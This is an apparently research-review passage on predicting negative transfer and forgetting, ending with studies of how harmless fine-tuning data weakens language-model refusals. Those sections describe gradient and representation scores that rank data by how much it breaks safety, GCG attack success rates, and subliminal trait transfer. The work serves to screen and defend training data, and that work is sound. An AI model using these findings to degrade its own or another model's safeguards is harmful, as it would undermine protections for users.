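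One part of the study ranked source datasets for a fixed target. The task was to label every pixel of an image, and each of 17 datasets served as the target in turn. LogME was the best of the five scores in 56% of the variations and N-LEEP in 4%. When the aim was to choose an architecture for classifying images, N-LEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. Agostinelli and colleagues also measured how well the rankings of the five scores agreed when only the target dataset changed. Agreement was 0.23 for the pixel task and 0.62 for classification, where 1 is perfect agreement.

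They also tested the effect of class counts directly, by drawing 100 smaller targets from each of four datasets. When the number of classes varied, the class count gave an average weighted tau of 0.87, close to GBC's 0.90, while LogME scored −0.78. When every target had half of the classes, GBC fell to 0.54 and LogME rose to 0.46. These results support the same explanation for the reversals in Sorkhei and colleagues' comparison.

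Standard tests of model selection have a similar weakness. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined a widely used set of 11 image networks, several of which are the same design in different sizes. They ranked the networks in one fixed order for every target, based mainly on size, and got an average weighted tau of 0.91 over six targets. LogME, the best of the six transferability scores, averaged 0.57. The fixed order relies on known results, so it isn't an out-of-sample forecast either, but it shows that a ranking can score well on this test without any information about the target.

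Singh and colleagues also checked whether larger differences in score meant larger differences in accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points. It would be difficult to convert such a score into a predicted transfer gain, even if its ranking were correct.

In medical imaging, a different sample of the training data can change how a score ranks source networks. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores on eight targets. For breast ultrasound, they drew five random samples of 5% of the training data, about 27 images each. LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells as the best source for four of the samples and the worst for the fifth. After fine-tuning, the same network actually came third, sixth or tenth, depending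 on which ultrasound images they used. No score can reliably predict a ranking that changes this much. In some cases, the sources also differed little in performance. On the blood-cell target, for example, every source led to an AUROC of at least 0.99.

Even with all the training data, the scores agreed poorly with fine-tuning results. Claßen and colleagues add that current scores do not indicate when transfer would do harm. For three targets, all abdominal organ scans, publicly available networks trained only on the target did slightly better than every fine-tuned network in the study, although the training set-ups differed.

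How well the scores predict transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Feature Space Perturbation* (2025) reports that the average rank correlation of existing scores fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when the fine-tuning method changed. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) proposes a more stable measure, the distance between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. But that distance can be measured only after fine-tuning, so it cannot forecast transfer.

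### Tests on language models

Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026), in *RADAR*, came closer to testing for negative transfer than the image comparisons did. They fixed a target dataset, added one source dataset at a time to the training data, and measured the change in accuracy on the target. The text datasets were reviews and other short texts labelled positive, negative or neutral, and they treated each language as a separate dataset. Their own measure, RADAR, tracks how representations move from layer to layer and compares these movements within and between datasets.

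The table shows Spearman's rho between each measure and the transfer gain, averaged over the network's layers. A positive value means that the measure tended to rank sources with larger gains higher. The first row, the distance between the average representations of two datasets, is derived from the differences that Cadet and colleagues report.

| Measure | DomainNet images, CLIP | DomainNet images, DINOv3 | EuroEval text, Qwen3 | EuroEval text, Gemma | Amazon text, Qwen3 | Amazon text, Gemma |
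|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Optimal transport distance | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| LEEP | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| LogME | 0.31 | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| H-score | 0.42 | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RADAR | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

On text, most of the correlations are close to zero, and all of LogME's have the wrong sign. RADAR did best on DomainNet and on EuroEval with Gemma, but Cadet and colleagues used those two benchmarks to choose its settings. On the Amazon reviews and two other image collections, its correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.16. Averaging over layers may hide a few layers with good correlations, but a developer would need to know in advance which ones they were.

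The models in this test only turn text into representations, and the researchers trained a small classifier on top without changing the model. There is less evidence on fine-tuning a chatbot, which changes the weights that all its abilities share. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared properties of training datasets with the gains they produced on a range of tests. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model, predicted gains better than similarity in meaning between the training data and the test. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to give larger gains. Perplexity depends on the training data and the model but not on the test, so it isn't a measure of task similarity.

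Perplexity is less useful for choosing between models. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested 50 variants of a billion-parameter language model and found that perplexity was not enough to predict their performance after fine-tuning. A combination of other measures cut the prediction error rate by more than half.

The most promising result for spillover between abilities comes from *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), which tried to predict how training on mathematics would affect other subjects. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representations into many separate features. Before fine-tuning, the researchers put two worked solutions from the training data into the model's prompt and found the 100 features that changed most. They scored each subject by its connection to those features. After they fine-tuned three language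 models on 817 mathematics problems, the scores correlated at more than 0.75 with the changes in accuracy across the subjects of a general knowledge test.

The researchers computed these scores without training the model, and the outcomes included subjects that the training did not target. But they fine-tuned all three models on the same small dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the scores can be used to distinguish harmful datasets from harmless ones. The correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of accuracy, so it would have been the same if accuracy after fine-tuning had been another ten points lower in every subject.

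## Why can similar tasks interfere more than dissimilar ones?

Training on a new task changes a model's answers on an old one only if the two tasks depend on some of the same weights. Very different tasks may share few weights and so not affect each other. Similar tasks share more, and whether that helps or hurts depends on whether they require the same answers. Harm can therefore increase with similarity or peak at moderate similarity, and a single measure of distance between tasks cannot show which will happen. Most of the theory comes from linear models and small networks, and researchers disagree about when the peak appears.

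### An example with two inputs

Take a model with two weights, whose output is the dot product of its weights and its input. It starts with both weights at zero and learns to answer 1 to the input (1, 0), so its weights become (1, 0). It then has to learn another input of length 1, whose cosine with the original input is c. The model already answers c to this new input. If the correct answer is y, the smallest change in the weights that produces it is (y − c) times the new input. That moves the answer to the original input by

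shift = (y − c) × c

Here y − c is the error the model has to correct, and c is the share of the correction that reaches the original input.

| Cosine c | Shift if y = 1 | Shift if y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

If both inputs have the same correct answer, the harm peaks at c = 0.5, because at c = 0 the correction doesn't affect the original input and at c = 1 there is nothing to correct. If the answers are opposite, the harm grows up to c = 1, where the new answer replaces the old one, as with the film reviews whose labels were swapped. For a given c, a measure that compares only the inputs has the same value in both columns. The gradient approximation also predicts no harm if a developer applies it just before the new training, because the model already fits the original input and the gradient of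 the loss on that input is zero.

### Similar features and similar readouts

The example has two kinds of similarity, between inputs and between answers. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, derived formulas for both in a linear model with randomly generated tasks. In each task, a few hidden factors determine both the input and the correct output. Feature similarity, ρa, is the correlation between the ways two tasks turn the factors into inputs. Readout similarity, ρb, is the correlation between the ways they turn the factors into outputs. If an untrained model has an error of 1, then on average

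transfer gain = ρa × (2ρb − ρa)

retention = 1 − ρa² × (ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1)

Hiratani measures the transfer gain as the fall in error on the target before the model trains on it. Retention compares the model's error on the source after learning both tasks with an untrained model's error. A retention of 1 means the model has forgotten nothing, and 0 means it does no better on the source than an untrained model. The two-input example gives the same formulas if c is ρa and the new answer is 1 or −1 with an average of ρb.

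Suppose two tasks have a feature similarity (ρa) of 0.8 and a readout similarity (ρb) of 0.3. The transfer gain is −0.16 and retention is 0.26. Swapping the two similarities raises the transfer gain to +0.39 and retention to 0.95, but a measure that averaged them would give 0.55 in both cases. The formula predicts negative transfer whenever ρa is more than twice ρb. For a given readout similarity, the gain is highest when the features are exactly as similar as the readouts. Beyond that point, more similar features reduce the gain because familiar inputs produce large outputs, which are mostly wrong when the readouts differ.

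Hiratani found the same pattern in a neural network trained on handwritten digits. The network still performed well on the old task after learning a new one that scrambled the pixels but kept the rule for the answers. When the new task changed the rule, both transfer and retention fell below the level of an untrained network.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) had already separated the two kinds of similarity in nonlinear networks. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, they trained a "student" network on a series of tasks, using a fixed "teacher" network to generate the correct answers for each one. This let them set the similarity of the tasks exactly. The student kept its first layer when the task changed but got a new output layer. With small teachers, it forgot the most when the teachers' features were moderately similar.

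With larger networks, the result depended on when Lee and colleagues measured forgetting. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts. By the end of a long run, forgetting was lowest when the tasks were identical. They suggest that learning the same task again can cause temporary forgetting while the network finds features that suit both output layers.

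Transfer also changed during training in the small networks. Similar features helped the student learn the new task faster at first, but later left it stuck at a high error. The same student learned the new task without trouble when it started from random weights. A developer who checked only early in training could therefore mistake negative transfer for positive transfer.

### Experiments on image networks

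*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with seemingly contradictory results. In one, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then learned another pair of categories. It forgot less when the new pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the other, a network learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, then trained on two more kinds of object. It forgot the original objects, which were more similar to the new ones, more than it forgot the animals.

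The researchers propose that the first task determines which images the network represents similarly. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals differently, so even an animal task overlaps with what it has learned. A network that has learned both represents them separately, so further training on objects interferes less with what it learned about animals. To test this, the researchers added an "other" category of assorted pictures to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and the network then forgot less. The extra category didn't change the photographs in the two main tasks, so a distance computed from those photographs alone could not have predicted the improvement.

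They also varied similarity gradually by blending the images and labels of the old task with those of a dissimilar new one. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends. In another experiment, they trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into six groups, then trained it further with different species making up the small and medium mammals. In this small case of spillover, performance on the four unchanged groups fell more for large carnivores, the group most similar to the changed ones, than for vehicles, food containers or electrical devices.

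### When the peak disappears

The peak at intermediate similarity does not appear in every model. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied a linear model that learns a task and then a version of it with part of the input space randomly rotated. The answers stay the same. If α is the share of dimensions rotated, worst-case average forgetting in a model with far more weights than its data require is

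forgetting = α² × (1 − α)²

This equals the square of the shift in the two-input example with y = 1 and c = 1 − α, and it peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are rotated. But in a model with just enough weights to fit the data, forgetting is 2α, so the least similar task always causes the most forgetting. Under the general formula, forgetting still rises steadily with dissimilarity when the model has ten weights for every independent direction in the data. By about twenty weights per direction, it peaks at intermediate similarity. Goldfarb and colleagues found both patterns in neural networks trained on scrambled images.

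Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity also depends on the network's starting weights. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found this peak in networks whose neurons specialise, meaning that a few neurons learn the first task and leave the others free. A very different task can then use the free neurons. If every neuron takes part in the first task, the network reuses all of them for the next one, and forgetting falls steadily as similarity rises.

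Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, found the reverse when they analysed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They found the peak in forgetting when the network had not yet specialised, and a steady fall when it had. Part of the difference may arise because they compared forgetting in specialised networks at equal progress on the new task. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning before specialisation but just as much afterwards, so training fewer weights does not reliably prevent harm.

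A 2013 study also found that task similarity had an inconsistent effect on forgetting, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The effect varied with the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. A forecaster would therefore need to know about the network as well as the tasks to predict even whether similarity increases or reduces forgetting.

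### A threshold between harm and help

In one simple setting, theory gives an exact break-even point, which most similarity measures lack. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, studied perceptrons, models with a single layer of weights. They trained one on the source task, copied some of its weights to the target model, froze them, and trained the rest on the target. The similarity of the tasks is the cosine between the weight vectors that generate their correct answers. With a squared-error loss and no penalty on large weights, copying helps only if this cosine exceeds

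threshold = 1 − k × (1/(t − 1) − 1/(s − 1))

where s and t are the numbers of source and target training examples per weight, both greater than 1. The constant k depends on how poorly a linear model fits the answers. It is 0.5 if the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs with negative values replaced by zero.

| Source examples per weight | Target examples per weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
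| 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |

The best choice switches from copying no weights to copying all of them when the cosine passes the threshold, a sudden change that Dhifallah and Lu call a phase transition. For two tasks with a cosine of 0.8, transfer helps in the first row but not in the second, which differs only in having more target data. Transfer never helps in the third row, because the cosine would need to be above 1, the maximum. The formula supports the usual assumption that dissimilarity causes negative transfer, but the threshold depends on the amount of data. The formula also requires the weights that generated the answers, which researchers know only in simulations.

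The first and third rows can describe the same two tasks with their roles reversed. If the cosine is 0.8, transfer from the task with more data helps, and transfer in the other direction hurts. A symmetric distance has the same value in both directions, so no cut-off on it can predict both results.

Transfer can also be asymmetric when the tasks have equal amounts of data. Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example have a cosine of 0.5 and correct answers of 1 and 0.2. A model that has learned only the first outputs 0.5 for the second, so its squared error there is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for an untrained model that outputs 0. A model that has learned only the second outputs 0.1 for the first, which lowers the squared error there from 1 to 0.81. Transfer hurts in one direction and helps in the other, although the cosine is the same. Kim and colleagues measured such asymmetry between language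 tasks, and a later section describes it between traits.

### The order of several tasks

With more than two tasks, the effect of similarity also depends on the order in which they are learned. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extended the linear model to a sequence of tasks and calculated the total error across all of them at the end of the sequence. With seven tasks and an average feature similarity of 0.3, making the first and second tasks more alike raises the total error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it.

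Li and Hiratani derived two rules for ordering tasks that are positively correlated on average. The tasks should run from least to most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. In a chain of five tasks, A to E, where each task is most like its neighbours, the order A, B, C, D, E was among the worst and A, E, C, D, B was among the best. The final error of the worst order was about seven times that of the best. Both rules also outperformed their opposites on three image datasets. To apply the rules, Li and Hiratani trained a network on each task, tested it on the others, and averaged the results for the two directions between each pair. A symmetric measure can therefore help order tasks even though it cannot predict whether every transfer will help or hurt.

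Geometry helps explain why it can be better for consecutive tasks to be dissimilar. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, assumed that some set of weights solves every task. In a linear model, the weights that solve one task form a flat surface, and learning the task moves the model to the nearest point on that surface. If the next task's surface is at a small angle to the current one, the model barely moves and makes little progress towards the shared solution. A larger angle can bring it much closer. Training on the most distant task next each time worked better than random ordering on simulated data and on CIFAR-100. However, Tsipory and colleagues also constructed sets of tasks for which a single pass in such an order leaves a substantial error however many tasks there are, while random orders converge.

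*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Forgetting increased as the new task shared fewer classes with the first, and as more dissimilar tasks came between two similar ones. Similarity there meant shared classes, whereas Li and Hiratani varied the inputs in their chain and kept the readouts identical. The results may therefore concern different kinds of similarity, and neither rule is safe to apply to a new set of tasks without testing it.

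### Why bounds do not predict harm

A well-known theory of domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data unlike its training data, does connect distance with error. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that for a classifier chosen from a given class of models,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D measures the distance between the source and target inputs. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ is the lowest total error on source and target that any single model in the class can achieve.

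If the source error is 5%, D is 0.30 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 40%. If a model trained only on the target has an error of 20%, the bound allows the source model to be much better or much worse, so it does not show whether transfer helps or hurts. D can also be large when transfer does no harm, because it depends on the pair of models most sensitive to the change, which may be very different from the model that training produces.

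A small D does not guarantee safety either. If two datasets have identical inputs and swapped labels, D is zero, but any model that is right on one is wrong on the other, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate on the target. Calculating λ requires labels from the target, and developers usually have to assume that it is small. For spillover, that means assuming that the new training data and the old behaviour don't require conflicting answers, which is what a safety screen has to test.

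Bounds on forgetting have the same weakness. Ramasesh and colleagues proved that if only the output layer changes, a training step can change an old answer by at most the product of the learning rate, the overlap between old and new features, and the size of the new task's loss gradient. As in Doan and colleagues' analysis, overlap makes forgetting possible but not certain. For example, repeating the old task gives the greatest overlap but does no harm. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, the bound never falls as tasks become less similar, but that alone doesn't mean actual forgetting keeps rising.

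### From small models to large ones

These results rest on assumptions that do not hold when developers fine-tune a large language model. Hiratani's formulas are averages over random tasks in a linear model that trains on each task until its error stops falling. The networks of Lee, Jarvis, Marchetta and their colleagues have two layers, learn from unstructured random inputs, and have a separate output layer for each task. Tsipory and colleagues assume that one set of weights solves every task, which excludes contradictory labels, the most harmful case in the two-input example. A language model starts with features learned from large amounts of text, uses one output layer for every task, and may stop fine-tuning long before its error levels off.

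Developers should therefore not use a peak at a cosine of 0.5 or a threshold of 0.67 as a cut-off for a language model. Marchetta and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures. Their method for reducing forgetting also worked in ResNet-18, a deeper image network, but their curves relating similarity to forgetting come from the two-layer model. The counterexamples are more widely useful than the numbers because they show that input similarity cannot determine harm even in a model with two weights. A developer therefore needs direct evidence before relying on it in a model with billions of weights.

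Some evidence from language models suggests that shared components are involved in the damage. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that matter most for each of two tasks in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B. The more of these components the tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one task tended to damage the other. In every combination tested, freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task, by 2% to 84% over ordinary fine-tuning. But freezing weights limits every kind of change, so this improvement alone doesn't prove that the overlap caused the damage.

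## Can a model's representations of training data forecast safety damage?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. Researchers have tried to forecast this kind of spillover from the representations and gradients that the training data produce in the model. Their scores can often identify the more damaging examples in a dataset, and filtering out those examples has made several models safer. But there is little evidence that such scores can predict whether a new dataset will do harm. Most tests cover only a few datasets, and some require measurements from a model already trained on the data.

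### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers, can weaken these refusals, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

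In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested whether some harmless examples damage safety more than others. They ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly by how closely their representations or gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat matched those of harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate on 520 harmful requests was zero. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 13%. Fine-tuning on the 100 closest matches to harmful answers raised it to 71% when ranked by representations and 67% when ranked by gradients, compared with 66% for 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, the rate was 8% for random examples, 32% for the closest matches by representation and 53% by gradient.

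The gradient ranking worked only when it used the right reference answers. The figures above come from a score that adds closeness to harmful answers and subtracts closeness to refusals of the same requests. The table compares this score with one that uses only the harmful answers.

| Dataset | Gradients compared with | Attack success rate, 100 rated most dangerous | Attack success rate, 100 rated safest |
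|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers and refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When the score compared examples only with harmful answers, those it rated safest did more damage than those it rated most dangerous in both datasets. A developer who used this score to filter Dolly would have removed examples that did little damage and kept some that did a lot. Including the refusals put the two groups in the right order, but He and colleagues tested this correction on the same two datasets where the simpler score had failed. Even with the correction, the examples rated safest in Dolly did more damage on average than random ones (17.5% compared with 8.2%), although results varied widely between runs. The table covers only the two ends of each ranking,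 so it does not show how well the score orders the thousands of examples in between. In the method's favour, the examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat.

Training on examples with good scores can still damage safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of 100 harmless examples with different amounts of gradient conflict. In one setting, avoiding the examples with the most conflict lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 54%. But the rate stayed above 52% in every setting, even when conflict was lowest. The paper concludes that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but drift alone is enough to disrupt refusals.

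*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests how such drift builds up. During harmless fine-tuning, the model's weights moved gradually towards directions associated with unsafe behaviour. The paper scores each example by how far its update points in an unsafe direction, minus how far it points in a safe one. If most examples in a dataset push the weights slightly in an unsafe direction, ranking them by this score can identify the worst ones, but enough of the remaining examples will still do damage.

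Removing the worst-scoring examples can still make a model harder to attack. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training chatbots, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. The scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% that matched most closely and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for text to add to a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The attack success rate was up to 22% lower than after training on all of Tulu 3. Their filter also worked better than having a language model judge the safety of each example.

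This is the most practical result so far because the filter chose the data before the models trained on it. But the 22% is the best case, and the experiment tests a ranking of examples within one dataset. A developer deciding whether to use a dataset at all would need to know how much damage the whole dataset would do.

### Similarity between safety data and the later task

Similarity among the fine-tuning examples themselves can also be a warning sign. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a group of harmless examples that closely resembled one another could do even more damage than examples chosen for their closeness to harmful answers. They then asked whether the damage also depends on how closely the fine-tuning data resemble the safety data that taught the model to refuse.

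Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own guardrails. They trained base models on ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe response. For each later task, they ranked a pool of 7,774 safety examples by the average cosine similarity between each one's representation and those of the task's examples. They trained separate models with the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the least similar, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on the task and measured harmfulness, the percentage of its answers to harmful requests that a moderation model classified as unsafe.

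The table shows harmfulness after fine-tuning on two harmless tasks, Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

| Model | Task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.00 | 48.67 | 47.67 |
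| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.00 | 59.33 | 50.33 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.67 | 80.00 | 77.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |

Guardrails built on the most similar data gave higher harmfulness than those built on the least similar data in 31 of 32 comparisons. These covered all four models in the study, including two versions of Google's Gemma, and all four tasks, two of them chosen to damage safety. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful data, where harmfulness was 67.00 with the most similar data and 69.67 with the least similar. Some gaps were larger than the 10.33 points that the paper highlights. For Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples, harmfulness after SAMSum was 88.33 with the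 most similar data and 68.33 with the least similar.

The results for randomly selected safety data are harder to explain. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, Llama-2-7B did worst with random data, by eight points. Random data also gave the worst result in four of the other seven comparisons on Alpaca. If similarity determined how well a guardrail survives, random data should do better than the most similar data and worse than the least similar. Taking examples from either end of a ranking may change something besides their similarity to the task, such as how varied they are.

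Some of the gap also existed before fine-tuning on the task. For Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, initial harmfulness averaged 16.67 with the most similar data and 10.33 with the least similar. Part of the 10.33-point difference after SAMSum may therefore reflect an initially weaker guardrail. Llama-2-7B provides cleaner evidence because its initial scores differed by less than half a point, and gaps of 3 to 7 points appeared after fine-tuning on the harmless tasks.

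Other choices had larger effects than similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 32.33 if its safety training used all 7,774 examples, compared with 39.67 if it used only the 5,000 least similar. Mixing safety examples into the SAMSum data, at 3% of the total, lowered harmfulness from 39.00 to 4.33 even for the model trained on the 5,000 most similar safety examples.

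These results can be reconciled with those of He and colleagues, whose score treats closeness to refusals as protective, because that score compares gradients, which show the direction in which an example pushes the model, while Hsiung and colleagues compare representations. In the two-input example from the previous section, the similarity of the inputs determined how strongly two tasks affected each other, and the answers determined the direction of the effect. A harmless task whose representations resemble those of the safety data may therefore use many of the same weights. Because the task almost never calls for a refusal, learning it can overwrite the refusals.

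Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's dataset with the safety data behind several models, then fine-tune the model whose safety data are least similar. Their experiments support that use because they held the task fixed and varied the safety data. Screening training data instead means comparing different datasets with the same model's safety data. The experiments did not test whether a dataset more similar to the safety data does more damage to that model.

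### Data2Behavior

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a whole dataset would affect a model without training the model on it, a task they call Data2Behavior. Many of their tests involve subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, researchers can tell one model that it loves pandas and have it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists may then name the panda as its favourite animal more often, even though neither a keyword search nor a reader would find pandas in the lists.

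The method starts by running every training example through the untrained model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. At each layer, it averages the activations for the last token (a word or part of a word) of each example:

h = average of the last-token activations over the dataset

It then asks the untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and adds a multiple of this average to the activations at each layer:

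new activation = original activation + α × h

The predicted rate is how often the altered model gives the answer in question. The scaling coefficient α controls the strength of the change. The idea is that the average contains a faint trace of the trait, and the addition makes this trace strong enough to affect the answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B with four biased datasets, which they had filtered to remove any mention of the target. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on ordinary data. The table shows how often the model named each target as its favourite.

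| Target | Before | Predicted | After biased data | After ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 13.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 9.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The predicted change for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. All four predicted changes were between +7 and +13 points, while the actual changes ranged from −72 to +89. The average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change. The method got the direction right for three of the four targets, the same number as always predicting an increase.

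The last column helps explain the New York result. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York to 0.8%, so the fall was mostly drift. Compared with that control, the biased data left the preference slightly higher. The method may have detected the bias correctly and missed a much larger change that had nothing to do with it. (The unchanged figures for the other three targets are not exact, because Wang and colleagues replaced small changes with the starting value.)

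It is also unclear whether these figures are forecasts. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and write that they "select the best result as our prediction". If "best" means closest to the outcome, they used the outcome to choose the prediction. An appendix describes a different rule, which is to use the largest α at which the model still produces coherent text. A developer could follow that rule without knowing the outcome. The prediction depends heavily on α. With an average taken from eight training examples, the predicted preference for Reagan was 15.4% at α = 1, 21.0% at α = 2 and 2.4% at α = 3, where the text was becoming incoherent.

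The safety results suggest that the researchers followed the appendix's rule, at least for safety. They measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts, and the rate was 40.75% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
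| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

For the two sets of instructions, α = 1 would have given predictions of 43.25% and 46.90%, closer to the outcomes than the table's predictions, which used α = 2. So the researchers did not simply choose the closest match. The method predicted an increase for all four datasets, and all four rates rose, but this is weak evidence because a rule that selects the strongest coherent expression of a trait tends to predict increases. The method ranked the datasets poorly, with a Spearman's rho of −0.6 between predicted and actual rates. Four datasets are too few to draw a conclusion from that figure, but a screen would need to rank datasets well.

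The method also predicted no notable change for the ordinary datasets and an increase for all the biased ones, while a keyword search and a language model that read the data detected nothing. For New York, as expected, activations towards the end of the biased examples assigned a higher probability to the city's name than activations for ordinary examples did. Wang and colleagues note that the task would be harder if a dataset mixed biased and ordinary examples, as real data usually would.

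The method took about 450 seconds on one GPU for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. The time saved is a fairly weak reason to use the method, because a developer who can fine-tune the model in 42 minutes could measure the real effect instead. It would matter more for a larger model or for many candidate datasets.

Averaging the activations also mixes the trait with everything else in the dataset, such as its subject and style. A persona vector isolates a single trait as a direction in the activations. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that an earlier study used such vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular persona.

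### Predicting the effects of preference training

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning data, preference data pair each prompt with two responses, one that the developer prefers (chosen) and one that the developer does not (rejected). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Any feature that appears more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones should therefore become more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

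Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs. They ran the responses through a sparse autoencoder and grouped the features that tend to occur together. For each pair of responses and each group of features,

score = (features active in the chosen response − features active in the rejected one) / features in the group

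Suppose a group of four features represents refusal language. If one feature is active in the chosen response and three are active in the rejected one, the score is −0.5. A negative average across the dataset predicts that the trained model will use this language less.

They also split the dataset into clusters of pairs whose responses cover similar topics. They then compare a group's average score inside a cluster with its average elsewhere to see whether the dataset rewards a feature only in certain contexts. The comparison also removes general effects, such as chosen responses activating more features because they are longer.

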